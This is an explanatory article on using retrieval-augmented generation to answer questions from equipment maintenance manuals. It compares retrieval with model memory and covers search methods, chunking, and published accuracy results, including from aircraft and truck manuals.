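# AI answers from equipment manuals: how retrieval works and whether it is more reliable than memory

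## Manuals, model memory and what counts as reliable

A language model can answer a question about equipment from memory, using only what it learned in training, or from passages that a search program finds in the manual. The second method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Which method is more reliable depends on the question, the manual and the search, and the choice matters most when a wrong number can wreck a machine or injure someone.

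On a Cessna 172, a small propeller aeroplane, the correct torque for a fitting on half-inch steel tubing with steel inserts is 450 to 500 inch-pounds. A mechanic would find that range in one column of one table in a 961-page maintenance manual. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Technician Search Burden*, asked for the torque using a RAG system they had built on the manual. The system retrieved five pages, with the right one first, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read them and gave the correct range along with the table and column it came from. When they asked how to remove a VHF radio antenna, the search missed the page with the procedure and returned a drawing of the antenna instead. GPT-4.1 still wrote five plausible steps, but it left out the manual's first step, switching off the master switch.

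### What a manual contains

Ha and colleagues sorted the contents of the Cessna manual into procedures, diagrams, cautions and specifications, and a single job can easily require all of them. For industrial plants, OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a US workplace safety rule, requires written operating procedures for every phase from first startup to emergency shutdown, including when to shut down and who is responsible for doing it. The employer must also document the operating limits, what happens if the process leaves them and how to bring it back. Laboratory protocols are often looser, but they also centre on ordered steps and exact quantities.

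Each of these instructions has an applicability, meaning the models, serial numbers, software versions and dates it holds for. The Cessna manual covers aircraft of the 1996 and later series. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of discrepancies between translations of farm machinery manuals, used a cultivator manual marked edition 08 and a sprayer manual in 26 languages. The edition also matters legally. Under eCFR's *Performance rules (general)*, a section of the US aviation regulations, anyone who maintains an aircraft must use the methods in the manufacturer's current manual or instructions, or other methods that the aviation authority accepts. OSHA requires employers to certify every year that their operating procedures are current and accurate.

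The manual may still lack something that the technician needs. In *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, Ha and Islam (2026) found that the maintenance manual for a Lycoming aircraft engine does not state which hand tools a job takes. The technician has to look up the bolt size in a separate parts catalogue and infer the wrench from it. Special tools do appear in the manual, but often only at the step that calls for them. They also cite an earlier count for the Airbus A320, in which maintenance on one connector drew on 62 manual sections and 11 supplementary documents. Looking something up can therefore mean finding passages in several places and combining them correctly.

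### Why memory is weak on this material

Models are bad at recalling obscure facts, such as the torque for one fitting on one aircraft. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that models answer a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents are relevant to it. *NanoKnow* (2026) found a similar pattern. When a model named nanochat answered from memory (a test condition called closed-book), it was more than twice as accurate on answers that occurred in more than fifty training documents as on answers that occurred in five or fewer. When the model was given relevant text, its accuracy depended less on how often the answer had occurred in training.

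Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, fitted a curve to the effect. They had 38 models list scholarly references on 24 topics, ran more than 8,900 of those references through an automated checker, and for 16 of the models fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a proxy for how much of the training data covers it), σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, and the Greek letters inside the bracket are fitted constants. The two variables explain 60% of the variance. Both enter as logarithms, so if a topic is ten times rarer, the input to σ falls by a fixed amount, and offsetting that with a larger model requires multiplying P by some factor.

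*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect errors on rare facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, which a model cannot derive from anything else it has learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20% of them wrong after its first stage of training. Torque values are less arbitrary, because they tend to rise with the size of the fitting. That may make the problem worse in practice, since a model can use the pattern to produce a believable number but needs more than the pattern to produce the right one.

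*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of memory. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of them. Without reasoning before they answered, however, these models could not recall 25 to 33% of the facts, and rare facts fared worst. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of what the models had stored but could not produce directly. So when a model fails to answer from memory, it need not mean that the fact is absent, and models released since then may well do better. But developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, and the test deliberately left out facts that change over time. A service manual for a particular pump has neither advantage. None of these studies used torque tables, so applying their results to manuals is an inference, though I think most engineers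 would find it a safe one.

Near-identical products add to the difficulty. Smith and colleagues cite earlier work in which common facts suppressed recall of rarer, related ones. For a machine sold in several variants, the equivalent would be a model giving the popular variant's pressure limit when asked about the rare one. A model also has no memory of revisions published after its training, and it is poor at telling older ones apart. In *Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test built on documents that change over time, models could recall that a text existed and still fail to identify which version applied on a given date.

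### How retrieval-augmented generation works

RAG has four steps: index, search, read and answer. Before anyone asks a question, software divides the documents into passages and indexes them. Typically it computes an embedding for each passage, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When someone asks a question, the software computes an embedding for the question and finds the passages with the closest embeddings. It adds the best few to the model's input along with the question, and the model reads them and writes an answer. In the Cessna system, each passage was a whole page, stored as an image to preserve tables and drawings.

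The term "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words, retrieved the best matches for each question, and joined them to the question as input for BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the system's answers matched exactly on 44.5% of questions, compared with 34.5% for T5, a closed-book model with 11 billion parameters. They also showed that swapping the index for a newer one updates what the system can answer, which is the most important property for a manual under revision.

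*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025) still uses that design as the baseline for 128 highly cited studies. The fields it lists include software engineering, medicine and finance, but not equipment maintenance, so much of what researchers know about RAG comes from other kinds of questions.

An agent is a model that calls tools in a loop to complete a task, and manual search may be one of those tools. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agents that split a goal into subtasks, look up information, run software, inspect the results and change the plan when something fails. One of King's examples, Coscientist, combined documentation search with automated chemistry experiments. The loop lets an agent search again after a poor first result. It also removes a safeguard, because an agent that retrieves a strange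 pressure limit may set the valve before a technician can question it.

### Correct, wrong or abstained

A system can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain, which means declining to answer instead of guessing. An answer is correct if it holds for this machine today, and faithful if it agrees with the retrieved text. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between errors relative to the world and errors relative to the supplied context in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* A torque value copied perfectly from last year's edition is faithful but may be wrong. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tested models on contracts, where an answer can fit every passage shown and still be wrong because a definition elsewhere in the document changes the meaning of a word. The antenna procedure had a different fault. GPT-4.1 made up a sequence of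 steps from a page that held only a drawing, though some of the steps happened to match the manual's. A step or value is a fabrication if neither the retrieved text nor any other evidence supports it.

Many tests count only correct answers, so a wrong answer costs no more than an abstention and guessing always pays. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a closed-book benchmark, deducts points for wrong guesses. For equipment the natural measure is expected loss:

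expected loss = P(wrong) × cost of a wrong answer + P(abstained) × cost of abstaining

In this example with invented numbers, a wrong answer carries 20 penalty points and an abstention carries 1, because the technician then has to open the manual. A system that is right 80% of the time and wrong 20% averages 0.20 × 20 = 4.0 penalty points per question. A second system that is right 75% of the time, wrong 5%, and abstains on the remaining 20% averages 0.05 × 20 + 0.20 × 1 = 1.2. The second system does better despite giving fewer correct answers, and it would do so as long as the penalty for a wrong answer was more than about 1.3 times the penalty for an abstention.

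With these penalties, though, a system that never answered would lose only 1.0. Answering has an expected loss of 20 × (1 − p), where p is the chance of being right, so it beats abstaining only when p is above 0.95. The second system is right in 75 of the 80 cases it answers, or just under 94%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test question itself. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. When t is 0.95, a wrong answer loses 19 points, which is equivalent to the penalties in the example. This rule gives the model an incentive to abstain when its confidence is below t, but it doesn't make that confidence accurate. Terven and colleagues used a similar scoring rule to train a separate component that decides which of a model's answers to release, and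 on one of their two question sets it still scored below a policy of never answering.

### When documentation beats memory

Retrieved text is sufficient if it contains everything needed for a correct answer. Let s be the chance that it is, a1 the model's accuracy with sufficient text, a2 its accuracy with insufficient text, and m its closed-book accuracy on the same questions. Documentation then beats memory on accuracy when

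s × a1 + (1 − s) × a2 > m

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the text is sufficient for 85% of questions, and that the model is right 95% of the time with sufficient text and 30% without it. The left side is then 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30, or about 0.85. The same retrieval system would therefore improve on a model with a closed-book accuracy of 0.70 but do worse than one at 0.90. The search would have to find sufficient text for about 62% of questions to match the weaker model and about 92% to match the stronger one.

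Whether documentation helps depends heavily on a2. If a model answered from memory whenever the text was insufficient, and its memory was as accurate on those questions as on the rest, a2 would equal m, and documentation would help whenever a1 was higher than m. The harm comes from text that looks relevant but leads the model away from a correct answer it would otherwise have given. Even without the right text, a2 can be above zero. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the Natural Questions items for which no retrieved document contained the answer.

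Accuracy and expected loss can also rank the same systems differently. In the example, the RAG system is wrong on nearly 15% of questions if it always answers. With a penalty of 20 for a wrong answer and 1 for abstaining, its expected loss is 2.95 per question, compared with 2.0 for the closed-book model, which has an accuracy of 0.90. If the RAG system abstains whenever its text is insufficient, its accuracy drops to 0.81, but its loss falls to 1.0, half that of the closed-book model. That only equals the loss from never answering, because the system is 95% accurate when its text is sufficient, which is exactly the break-even point at these penalties. To be worth consulting, it would have to exceed 95% accuracy on sufficient text and recognise when its text is insufficient.

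## Finding the right passage in a manual

A RAG system can answer from the manual only if its search returns the right passage. Researchers usually measure this with recall at k, the share of questions for which the needed passage is among the first k retrieved. For the Cessna system, Ha and colleagues measured a recall of 69% at k = 1, 88% at k = 3 and 93% at k = 5. The system gave GPT-4.1 five pages per question, so for roughly 7% of questions the right page was missing.

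Mean reciprocal rank also reflects how high the correct passage ranked. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, or 0 if the search finds none, and the measure is the average of those scores. Suppose the correct passage comes first for one question, comes fourth for another and is not found for a third. Recall at 3 is then 1/3, recall at 5 is 2/3, and mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 0)/3, or about 0.42.

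Even when recall is high, the model can lack text it needs. For instance, the test may count one page as the right one when a safe answer also needs a caution from another. The Cessna figures are also probably a little high, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the 400 test questions from the manual. Four maintenance experts reviewed them, but the questions are still likely to be closer to the manual's wording than what a technician would type.

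### Extracting text, tables and drawings

A PDF records where characters and lines go on a page, but often not which of them form a heading or a table row. Extraction software has to infer this structure, and it needs optical character recognition (OCR) to read words in scans and pictures. A search cannot find anything lost during extraction.

In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with 93 questions on eight AI research papers. One system extracted only running text and searched it by embedding. Another used OCR and rebuilt the tables. They ran both systems with six open-weight models and also gave the questions to four commercial models that accept images. An answer's score is the share of required phrases it contains.

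| Question needs | Running text only | OCR and tables | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.36–0.63 | 0.44–0.78 | 0.90–0.92 |
| A table | 0.08–0.23 | 0.08–0.23 | 0.77–0.92 |
| An image | 0.07–0.29 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.64–0.86 |
| Several formats, one paper | 0.13–0.34 | 0.22–0.35 | 0.72–0.80 |
| Several formats, several papers | 0.12–0.42 | 0.22–0.55 | 0.48–0.64 |

The OCR system scored higher on questions that span several papers, but it didn't have to search for those papers as the text-only system did. Its software used labels attached to each question to pick the relevant papers, then loaded up to 15,000 characters of each. On tables, its best score was no higher than the text-only system's. The commercial models did well until a question needed several papers, and then they stated a wrong or incomplete answer as fact 40 to 60% of the time. The exact percentages matter little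 because, judging by the scores, only ten questions were of this kind, and the models date from 2025. Maintenance jobs that draw on several documents present the same difficulty.

Tables can also be kept as data files, with the model writing a database query to fetch the value. *Cross-Format Retrieval-Augmented Generation in XR with LLMs for Context-Aware Maintenance Assistance* (Nagy, Spyridis and Argyriou, 2025) used this method. GPT-4o-mini gave a complete answer in 94% of runs on text, 98% on tables and 93% on questions that needed both. Llama 2, an older model, did so in 50% of runs on tables and 2% on the combined questions. The method avoids garbled rows, but the model has to write a correct query, and someone has to get the tables out of the PDF first.

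Some values appear only in a drawing. The Cessna manual gives the position of a 0.25-inch notch in the cabin door's weatherstrip in a figure, and a text-only index could easily lose it. The Cessna system can still find it, because it indexes page images. Its retrieval model, ColQwen2, divides each image into small patches and computes an embedding for every patch, and another for every token (a word or part of a word) in the question. The score of a page is

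score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

where qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token in the question and pⱼ is the embedding of the j-th patch. Each token counts only through its best-matching patch, so a small label in a drawing can raise the score of the whole page.

The system put the weatherstrip drawing first, but drawings were its weakest category. Counting only the top result (k = 1), recall was 47% for diagram questions and 74 to 78% for questions about procedures, cautions and specifications. Counting the top five (k = 5), it was 84% for diagrams and 100% for specifications. One failure involved a figure showing how to install an attitude sensor, the GRS 77. The page was titled "Forward Avionics Equipment Installation" and the figure did not include the sensor's name, so the search returned written procedures that mentioned it. A caption naming every part in the drawing would probably have helped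 more than a better model.

### Cutting the manual into passages

An embedding has a fixed length however long the text is. A single embedding of a chapter on ten different jobs will represent none of them precisely, so most systems cut the text into short passages.

A common compromise is to compare the question with short passages, then give the model the longer text around each match. In *chATLAS*, Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that uses this method to search the internal documents of ATLAS, a particle physics experiment at CERN with about 6,000 members. The assistant divides documents into blocks of 1,024 tokens and each block into four passages of 256. Varying the size of the short passages changed the rate of correct matches by only about 5%.

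Splitting a manual in the wrong place can be dangerous because a search may then return part of a procedure without its caution. Ha and colleagues asked which caution applies when installing the GIA 63, an avionics unit, in its rack. The procedure starts on page 333 of the file, breaks off for two pages of figures and continues on page 336, where the caution is. The search returned page 333 but not page 336. Three of the other four pages it returned were about different equipment and only mentioned the GIA 63. A technician who read page 333 alone might have no reason to think anything was missing.

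Splitting a manual into passages can separate a table's rows from its column headings. If the heading for a half-inch fitting is cut off from the row that gives its torque range, the passage contains a believable number but doesn't show which fitting it applies to. Repeating the headings in every passage is a simple fix. Indexing whole pages also works, unless a table continues onto the next page. Putting the whole manual in the prompt avoids splitting it, but makes every question more expensive.

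When a manual is cut into passages, a cross-reference such as "see section 7.3" is separated from the section it refers to. Every chapter of the Cessna manual can have its own Figure 201, so a reference to Figure 201 does not identify a drawing unless the chapter is known. A reference may also point to another document. In the test by Ha and Islam, the search found the right procedure for inspecting the oil pressure relief valve on a Lycoming engine, but the limit for the spring was in the latest revision of a separate table. An agent could search again for the table if somebody had added it to the collection.

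Ha and Islam handled one kind of cross-reference by hand. They matched bolts in the Lycoming manual to their sizes in the parts catalogue, because the two documents use different figure names. They stored the results in a table, which lists, for example, a 9/16-inch wrench for a 3/8-inch bolt. When GPT-4.1 answers from the retrieved pages, a program identifies the section or task in the answer and adds the tools listed for it. The tool list was right for six of eight test questions, two of which needed no tools. In the other two, the program treated a request about a whole section as one about a single task and left tools out.

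For cylinder removal, the search again missed the page where the procedure continued. The tool list was still complete because it came from the table, so a complete tool list does not show that the steps beside it are complete.

### Searching by keyword and by embedding

Keyword search compares the words in the question with the words in each passage. The usual formula is BM25, which *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* (2026) uses for drone regulations:

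BM25(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + b × L/L̄))

The sum runs over the terms t in the question Q. IDF(t) is a weight that is larger for rarer terms, f is the number of times the term occurs in passage D, L is the length of the passage, and L̄ is the average passage length. The constants k₁ and b are typically 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, a term that occurs once contributes its weight, a term that occurs twice contributes 1.375 times its weight, and further repetition never raises the contribution above 2.2 times its weight. A fault code that appears in only one passage of a manual has a very high weight, so that passage usually ranks first.

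A search that matches words can miss the right passage when the wording differs. Ha and colleagues point out that one aircraft manufacturer may call a part a washer while another calls it a spacer. Even a hyphen can matter, because software that splits E-217 into "E" and "217" no longer has the code as a single term.

Embedding search can find the spacer when the question says washer. It ranks passages by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction:

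cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

With embeddings of two numbers, a question at (4, 3) and a passage at (3, 4) have a similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The same question and a passage at (4, −3) have a similarity of (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. Egan and colleagues use embeddings of 768 numbers, but the arithmetic is the same.

Embeddings do badly with codes. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) notes that embeddings can blur fine technical distinctions and handle rare acronyms poorly. E-217 and E-271 may be different faults, but two passages about a compressor shutting down will have similar embeddings whichever code each contains.

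Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the rankings. The two kinds of score are on different scales, so reciprocal rank fusion ignores them and uses only the positions. Each passage receives the sum of 1/(60 + rank) over the two lists. Suppose a technician types "compressor stops, E-217" and the searches rank three passages as follows (the ranks are invented):

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
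|---|---|---|---|
| E-217: oil pressure low | 1 | 3 | 1/61 + 1/63 = 0.03227 |
| General advice on a compressor that stops | 2 | 2 | 1/62 + 1/62 = 0.03226 |
| E-271: oil temperature high | 8 | 1 | 1/68 + 1/61 = 0.03110 |

The right passage narrowly ranks first. If the embedding search had ranked it fourth, the general advice would have come first. If it had been missing from the embedding list, its score would have been 1/61, and any passage that both searches ranked 61st or better would have scored higher. Fusion favours passages on which the two searches agree, but only one of them is reliable for a fault code. For codes and part numbers, it would probably be safer to look up the exact string first and use the merged search only if that fails.

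Neither keyword search nor search by meaning can do much to distinguish between two models whose manuals are nearly the same. If the text differs only in a pressure limit, both passages will score almost equally in each search, and combining the results won't separate them. The model name may appear only on the cover, so the passage itself may not show which machine it covers. Reused text can mislead even within a single manual. One of GPT-4.1's answers about the Lycoming IO-360 included an instruction to record measurements in a checklist for IO-390 engines. That instruction may well come from the manual, and it didn't count as an error because the test scored only the tools. The usual remedy is to label every passage with its applicability and exclude the wrong models before ranking. The same labels make version-aware search possible.

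### Which changes improve the search

*From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026) compared ten search methods on 23,088 questions about 7,318 financial documents. Like equipment manuals, these documents combine text with tables, and the answer to every question is a number.

| Method | Recall at 5 | Mean reciprocal rank at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, searching with an invented answer | 0.544 | 0.318 |
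| Embeddings | 0.587 | 0.351 |
| BM25 | 0.644 | 0.411 |
| BM25 and embeddings, merged | 0.695 | 0.433 |
| Merged, with a description added to each document | 0.717 | 0.454 |
| Merged, then reranked | 0.816 | 0.605 |

BM25, a keyword search method, beat a modern embedding model, though the test favoured it somewhat. A model had rewritten the questions to include details such as the company name and the year, which keyword search is good at matching. Keyword search has the same advantage when a technician gives the model number and the fault code, but not when the technician describes a noise.

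Reranking produced the largest gain. An ordinary embedding search processes the question and the passages separately, which is fast because it can process the passages in advance. A reranker is a second model that reads the question together with each candidate passage, so it can detect when a passage has the right symptom but the wrong code. The gain came from reranking 50 candidates from the merged list. With only 20, recall at 5 fell to 0.458, well below the score without reranking. Akarsu and colleagues attribute the drop to the right document often being missing from the shorter list, but in their own results it was in the merged top ten for 80% of questions, so that can't be the whole explanation. It is therefore worth testing a reranker on the documents it will be used to search.

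The ATLAS results are similar. Egan and colleagues used a score that is higher when the right document appears nearer the top of the results. It was about 50% when they simply joined the two lists, 65% with reciprocal rank fusion, and 71% when they also added a reranker. They left the reranker out of the live system because it has to run once for every candidate, which was too slow for them. A short delay seems reasonable for a maintenance question where a wrong page can lead to an injury.

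Adding context to each passage also helps, because it restores some of what the passage loses when separated from the surrounding text. Including details such as the description of the source collection raised correct retrievals at ATLAS by about 15%. Egan and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini write a short description of where each passage fits in its document, and indexed the description with the passage. They also trained the embedding model further on question-answer pairs from the experiment. On their hardest source, a wiki with long procedures and large tables, the two changes together more than doubled the share of questions for which the right document came first. The descriptions alone improved results more than the extra training alone.

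The worst-performing method in the table asks a model to invent a plausible answer, then searches for text resembling it. On financial questions, the invented figures steered the search towards the wrong documents. At ATLAS, the method improved recall but often introduced made-up context, and Egan and colleagues decided against it. It looks like a poor choice for torque values, because a believable wrong number may match the entry for a different fitting.

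More elaborate systems have shown smaller gains. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Advanced Photon Source, a US X-ray facility, that combines keyword search, embeddings and a graph of related entities, and uses an agent to correct poor results. Recall of the essential facts rose from 63.8% with BM25 alone to 70.3% with the full system, and the other variants scored between 65.5% and 70.3%.

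### From better search to better answers

Better retrieval led to better answers in the financial test, but the answers improved less than the retrieval did. With GPT-4.1-mini reading the top five documents, the share of correct numbers rose from 25.1% with BM25 to 28.2% with the merged search. It reached only 35.0% when the model received the right document directly, so most of the errors in this test would have remained even with a perfect search. Earlier work on the same questions reported 72 to 79% under that condition, so the level depends on the set-up.

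Dai, Ischebeck and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Large Language Models for the Extraction of Information*, scored retrieval and answers separately on documents much closer to equipment manuals. The documents covered two particle accelerators at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, one of them 50 years old. The collection had 1,032 pages in English and 239 in German. At its core were 58 technical documents, most of them written by one physicist over 30 years. Naming schemes and the locations of electronics racks were in spreadsheets, schematics and databases that the system could not process, so the team typed some of that information into text files. Two experts wrote 100 questions with reference answers, 70 in English and 30 in German, and linked each question to the file that answers it.

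Retrieval worked better with passages of 800 characters than with passages of 1,600 or 2,000, on both recall and mean reciprocal rank. Splitting the text at paragraph boundaries did not clearly help. Returning five passages instead of three raised recall more than mean reciprocal rank, as expected, since a correct passage in fourth or fifth place adds little to mean reciprocal rank. Retrieval was worse for German questions than for English ones. Machine-translating the German passages into English improved it considerably for German questions and also improved it for English ones.

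Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google, wrote the answers, which were most accurate when it was given five passages of 800 characters. Translation helped with three passages, but not consistently with five. Five passages of 1,600 characters had the same recall as five of 800 but led to less accurate answers. Dai and colleagues traced the drop in accuracy to the software running the model, which by default accepted only 2,048 tokens and cut off longer inputs. The search had found the right text, but part of the input never reached the model. Gemma 3 then summarised passages out of context or ignored the question. It did neither in the other set-ups they compared at those two passage sizes.

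These answer scores are probably generous, because Gemma 3 also graded the answers and had instructions to accept partly correct ones. With 100 questions, a gap of a few points between two set-ups is a difference of only a few questions.

For the paragraph tests, they raised the limit to 6,000 tokens and tried giving the model the paragraphs before and after each match. Accuracy fell slightly. This seems to be only weak evidence against retrieving neighbouring text to catch a caution on the next page, because the prompt limited answers to two sentences and a grader that accepts partly correct answers won't penalise a missing warning. A better test would need questions whose reference answers include the caution, and a grader that marks an answer wrong if it leaves the caution out.

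## Accuracy of technical answers with and without documentation

Researchers can measure how much documentation helps by asking the same model the same questions with and without retrieved passages. Few have done this with equipment manuals. Existing comparisons range from large losses in accuracy to large gains, and they differ in too many other ways for an average to mean much.

### Matching symptoms to fault codes

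*An Evaluation Framework for Fault Diagnosis Using Technical Manuals in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Lukens, Bishof and colleagues, 2025) offers the comparison closest to a technician's work. It used a 1998 operator's manual for US Army trucks, which lists 224 malfunctions with troubleshooting steps for each. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 reports of the kind a driver might make, each based on the manual's text on one malfunction. GPT-3.5, a much older model, then suggested which malfunctions could explain each report.

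In the first test, GPT-3.5 answered in its own words. Its closest suggestion averaged 0.25 from memory and 0.34 to 0.36 with passages from the manual, on a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1. Some of that gain comes from matching the manual's vocabulary. The manual names faults by what the driver notices, such as a lot of moisture coming out of the air tanks, while GPT-3.5 tended to name causes, such as a worn drain valve. A technician might well find the cause more useful.

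In the second test, GPT-3.5 had to choose from the manual's own list of malfunctions, and its answer counted as correct if the right one was among its suggestions. With only the list, it was correct for 69.6% of reports. When it also had passages from the manual, its score fell to between 57.3% and 64.3%, depending on how Lukens and colleagues had prepared the text. A plain embedding search, with no language model choosing among the results, scored 86.3%.

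The list comes from the manual, so the 69.6% is not a true closed-book score. But it suggests that the passages added nothing useful to the list. In about 17% of cases, the model alone and the search alone both found the right malfunction while at least two of the three RAG versions missed it. Many of the 224 entries are very similar, so passages about neighbouring faults probably led GPT-3.5 to wrong answers. With 300 reports, a 5-point gap could be due to chance, but a 12-point gap is less likely to be.

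The search also had weaknesses. When a report described the temperature gauge rising into the red zone, the search returned entries that mention temperature but missed "Engine Overheats", which GPT-3.5 found. Current models would likely handle the passages much better than GPT-3.5 did. Still, showing the technician the top search results takes little compute, and it was the most accurate method in this test for matching a symptom to an entry in a fixed list.

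### Textbooks, papers and patents

In *Knowledge Enhanced Industrial Question-Answering Using Large Language Models*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report some of the largest gains from retrieval. They collected about 12,400 documents on five industries, including chemicals, metals and electricity. Most were patents, journal articles and theses, with few if any equipment manuals. Language models wrote questions from the text, and experts reviewed them. Experts then graded the models' answers to 1,000 of these questions. Retrieval raised the accuracy of ChatGLM2-6B from 50.5% to 73.9% and that of LLaMA2-7B from 42.9% to 70.6%. Both are small models from 2023. The gap between them shrank from 7.6 percentage points to 3.3, as one would expect if the documents supply what the weaker model lacks.

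These gains depended on a retrieval model that Liu and colleagues had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source as the test questions. Its mean reciprocal rank within the top five was 0.90, compared with 0.05 for a general-purpose model without that training. A company that used a general-purpose model to search its own manuals could easily see a much smaller gain, although current models are better than the one tested.

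In *ManuRAG*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 1,515 exercises from a standard manufacturing textbook. They indexed the textbook but not the official solutions, which GPT-4 compared with GPT-4o's answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step without the book, it scored 56.2% on calculations, 78.6% on multiple-choice questions and 40.5% on review questions. The best RAG version scored 62.0%, 87.6% and 45.8%. That version used GPT-4o to describe each figure and table in words before indexing, so an ordinary text search could find them.

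Other ways of handling images made the answers much less accurate. One version, which searched for images separately, scored 19.1% on calculations, 37 points below GPT-4o without the book. Two others scored about 61% on multiple choice, about 17 points below the model without the book. The worst retrieval set-ups in this test therefore lost more than the best one gained, even though all used the same textbook and model.

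### Equipment tests with no closed-book score

Two other tests are often relevant to equipment but can't show what documentation adds. For *FAB-Bench*, Qian, Yi and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions from more than 150 papers, more than 70 patents and a set of industry standards on semiconductor manufacturing, and kept 200. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers on six qualities, including factuality and completeness. In the condition labelled "without_kb" (without the knowledge base), the model receives the correct passages directly. This condition therefore separates search failures from reading failures but doesn't test the model's memory.

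*FAB-Bench* shows how much the amount of text can matter. With a limit of 4,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.62 out of 1, Qwen-Plus 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.47. At 28,000 tokens, all three averaged about 0.87. At 32,000, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved slightly while the other two fell to about 0.84 or 0.85, possibly because irrelevant text began to interfere. However, Qian and colleagues also raised the limit on answer length from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens as the context grew. Longer answers are likely to score better on completeness and technical depth, so the extra passages may not account for all of the improvement.

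*A Multimodal Manufacturing Safety Chatbot* (Singh, Hamilton and colleagues, 2025) describes a training assistant that draws on OSHA rules, official safety alerts and the manufacturers' manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. The researchers tested 24 set-ups on 60 questions about the robot, using GPT-5 mini and the smaller GPT-5 nano, and GPT-5 graded the answers. The best set-up answered 86.7% of the questions correctly. The choice of search method affected accuracy more than the choice of model. Averaged over the other settings, accuracy ranged from 50% with one graph-based search to 77% with OpenAI's hosted search, compared with 62% for nano and 73% for mini.

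Singh and colleagues told the models to use only the retrieved sources and never tested them without any. The robot's manual is public, so GPT-5 mini may already have known some of the answers. If it could score 80% from memory, the best set-up added less than 7 points and the worst search lowered accuracy considerably. If it could score only 30%, every search raised accuracy on average. Testing the model on 60 questions without sources would have measured its score from memory for a few cents.

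### General knowledge and medicine

Researchers have run cleaner comparisons in fields other than equipment. *AutoRAGBench* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents build RAG systems, but its baselines also measure how much retrieval helps. Five small open-weight models answered 8,000 test questions across nine tasks, which drew on Wikipedia, news, research papers, medical abstracts and databases of linked facts. A program rather than a model scored the answers by comparing them with reference answers.

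The models, which have only a few billion parameters, averaged 25.3 points from memory. A large model would score much higher from memory. Keyword search with BM25 raised the average to 36.7. A stronger baseline, which merged keyword and embedding search and then reranked the results, reached 46.4. The best agent-built systems, which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol created, reached 56.1. More than 60% of the total gain came from improving the search beyond keyword matching.

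*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) compared eight models with and without RAG on five English sets of multiple-choice medical questions. With RAG, each model received eight passages from a collection of Wikipedia text and medical research abstracts. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 85.2%, and GPT-3.5's from 62.0% to 71.7%. The average improved for all eight models, although there were losses on some of the sets.

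In the table's three textbook rows, the scores without documents are for step-by-step reasoning, and the scores with documents are for the best RAG version. The last column gives the change in the shortfall from 100%, which is roughly the change in errors.

| Questions | Number | Model | Checked against or by | Without documents | With documents | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck malfunctions, chosen from a list | 300 | GPT-3.5 | Known malfunction | 69.6 | 57.3–64.3 | Up 17–40% |
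| Industrial papers and patents | 1,000 | ChatGLM2-6B | Experts | 50.5 | 73.9 | Down 47% |
| Industrial papers and patents | 1,000 | LLaMA2-7B | Experts | 42.9 | 70.6 | Down 48% |
| Textbook, calculations | 309 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 56.2 | 62.0 | Down 13% |
| Textbook, multiple choice | 471 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 78.6 | 87.6 | Down 42% |
| Textbook, review questions | 735 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | 40.5 | 45.8 | Down 9% |
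| Nine general tasks | 8,000 | Five small models | Reference answers | 25.3 | 46.4 | Down 28% |
| Medical multiple choice | Five sets | GPT-4o | Answer key | 80.2 | 85.2 | Down 25% |

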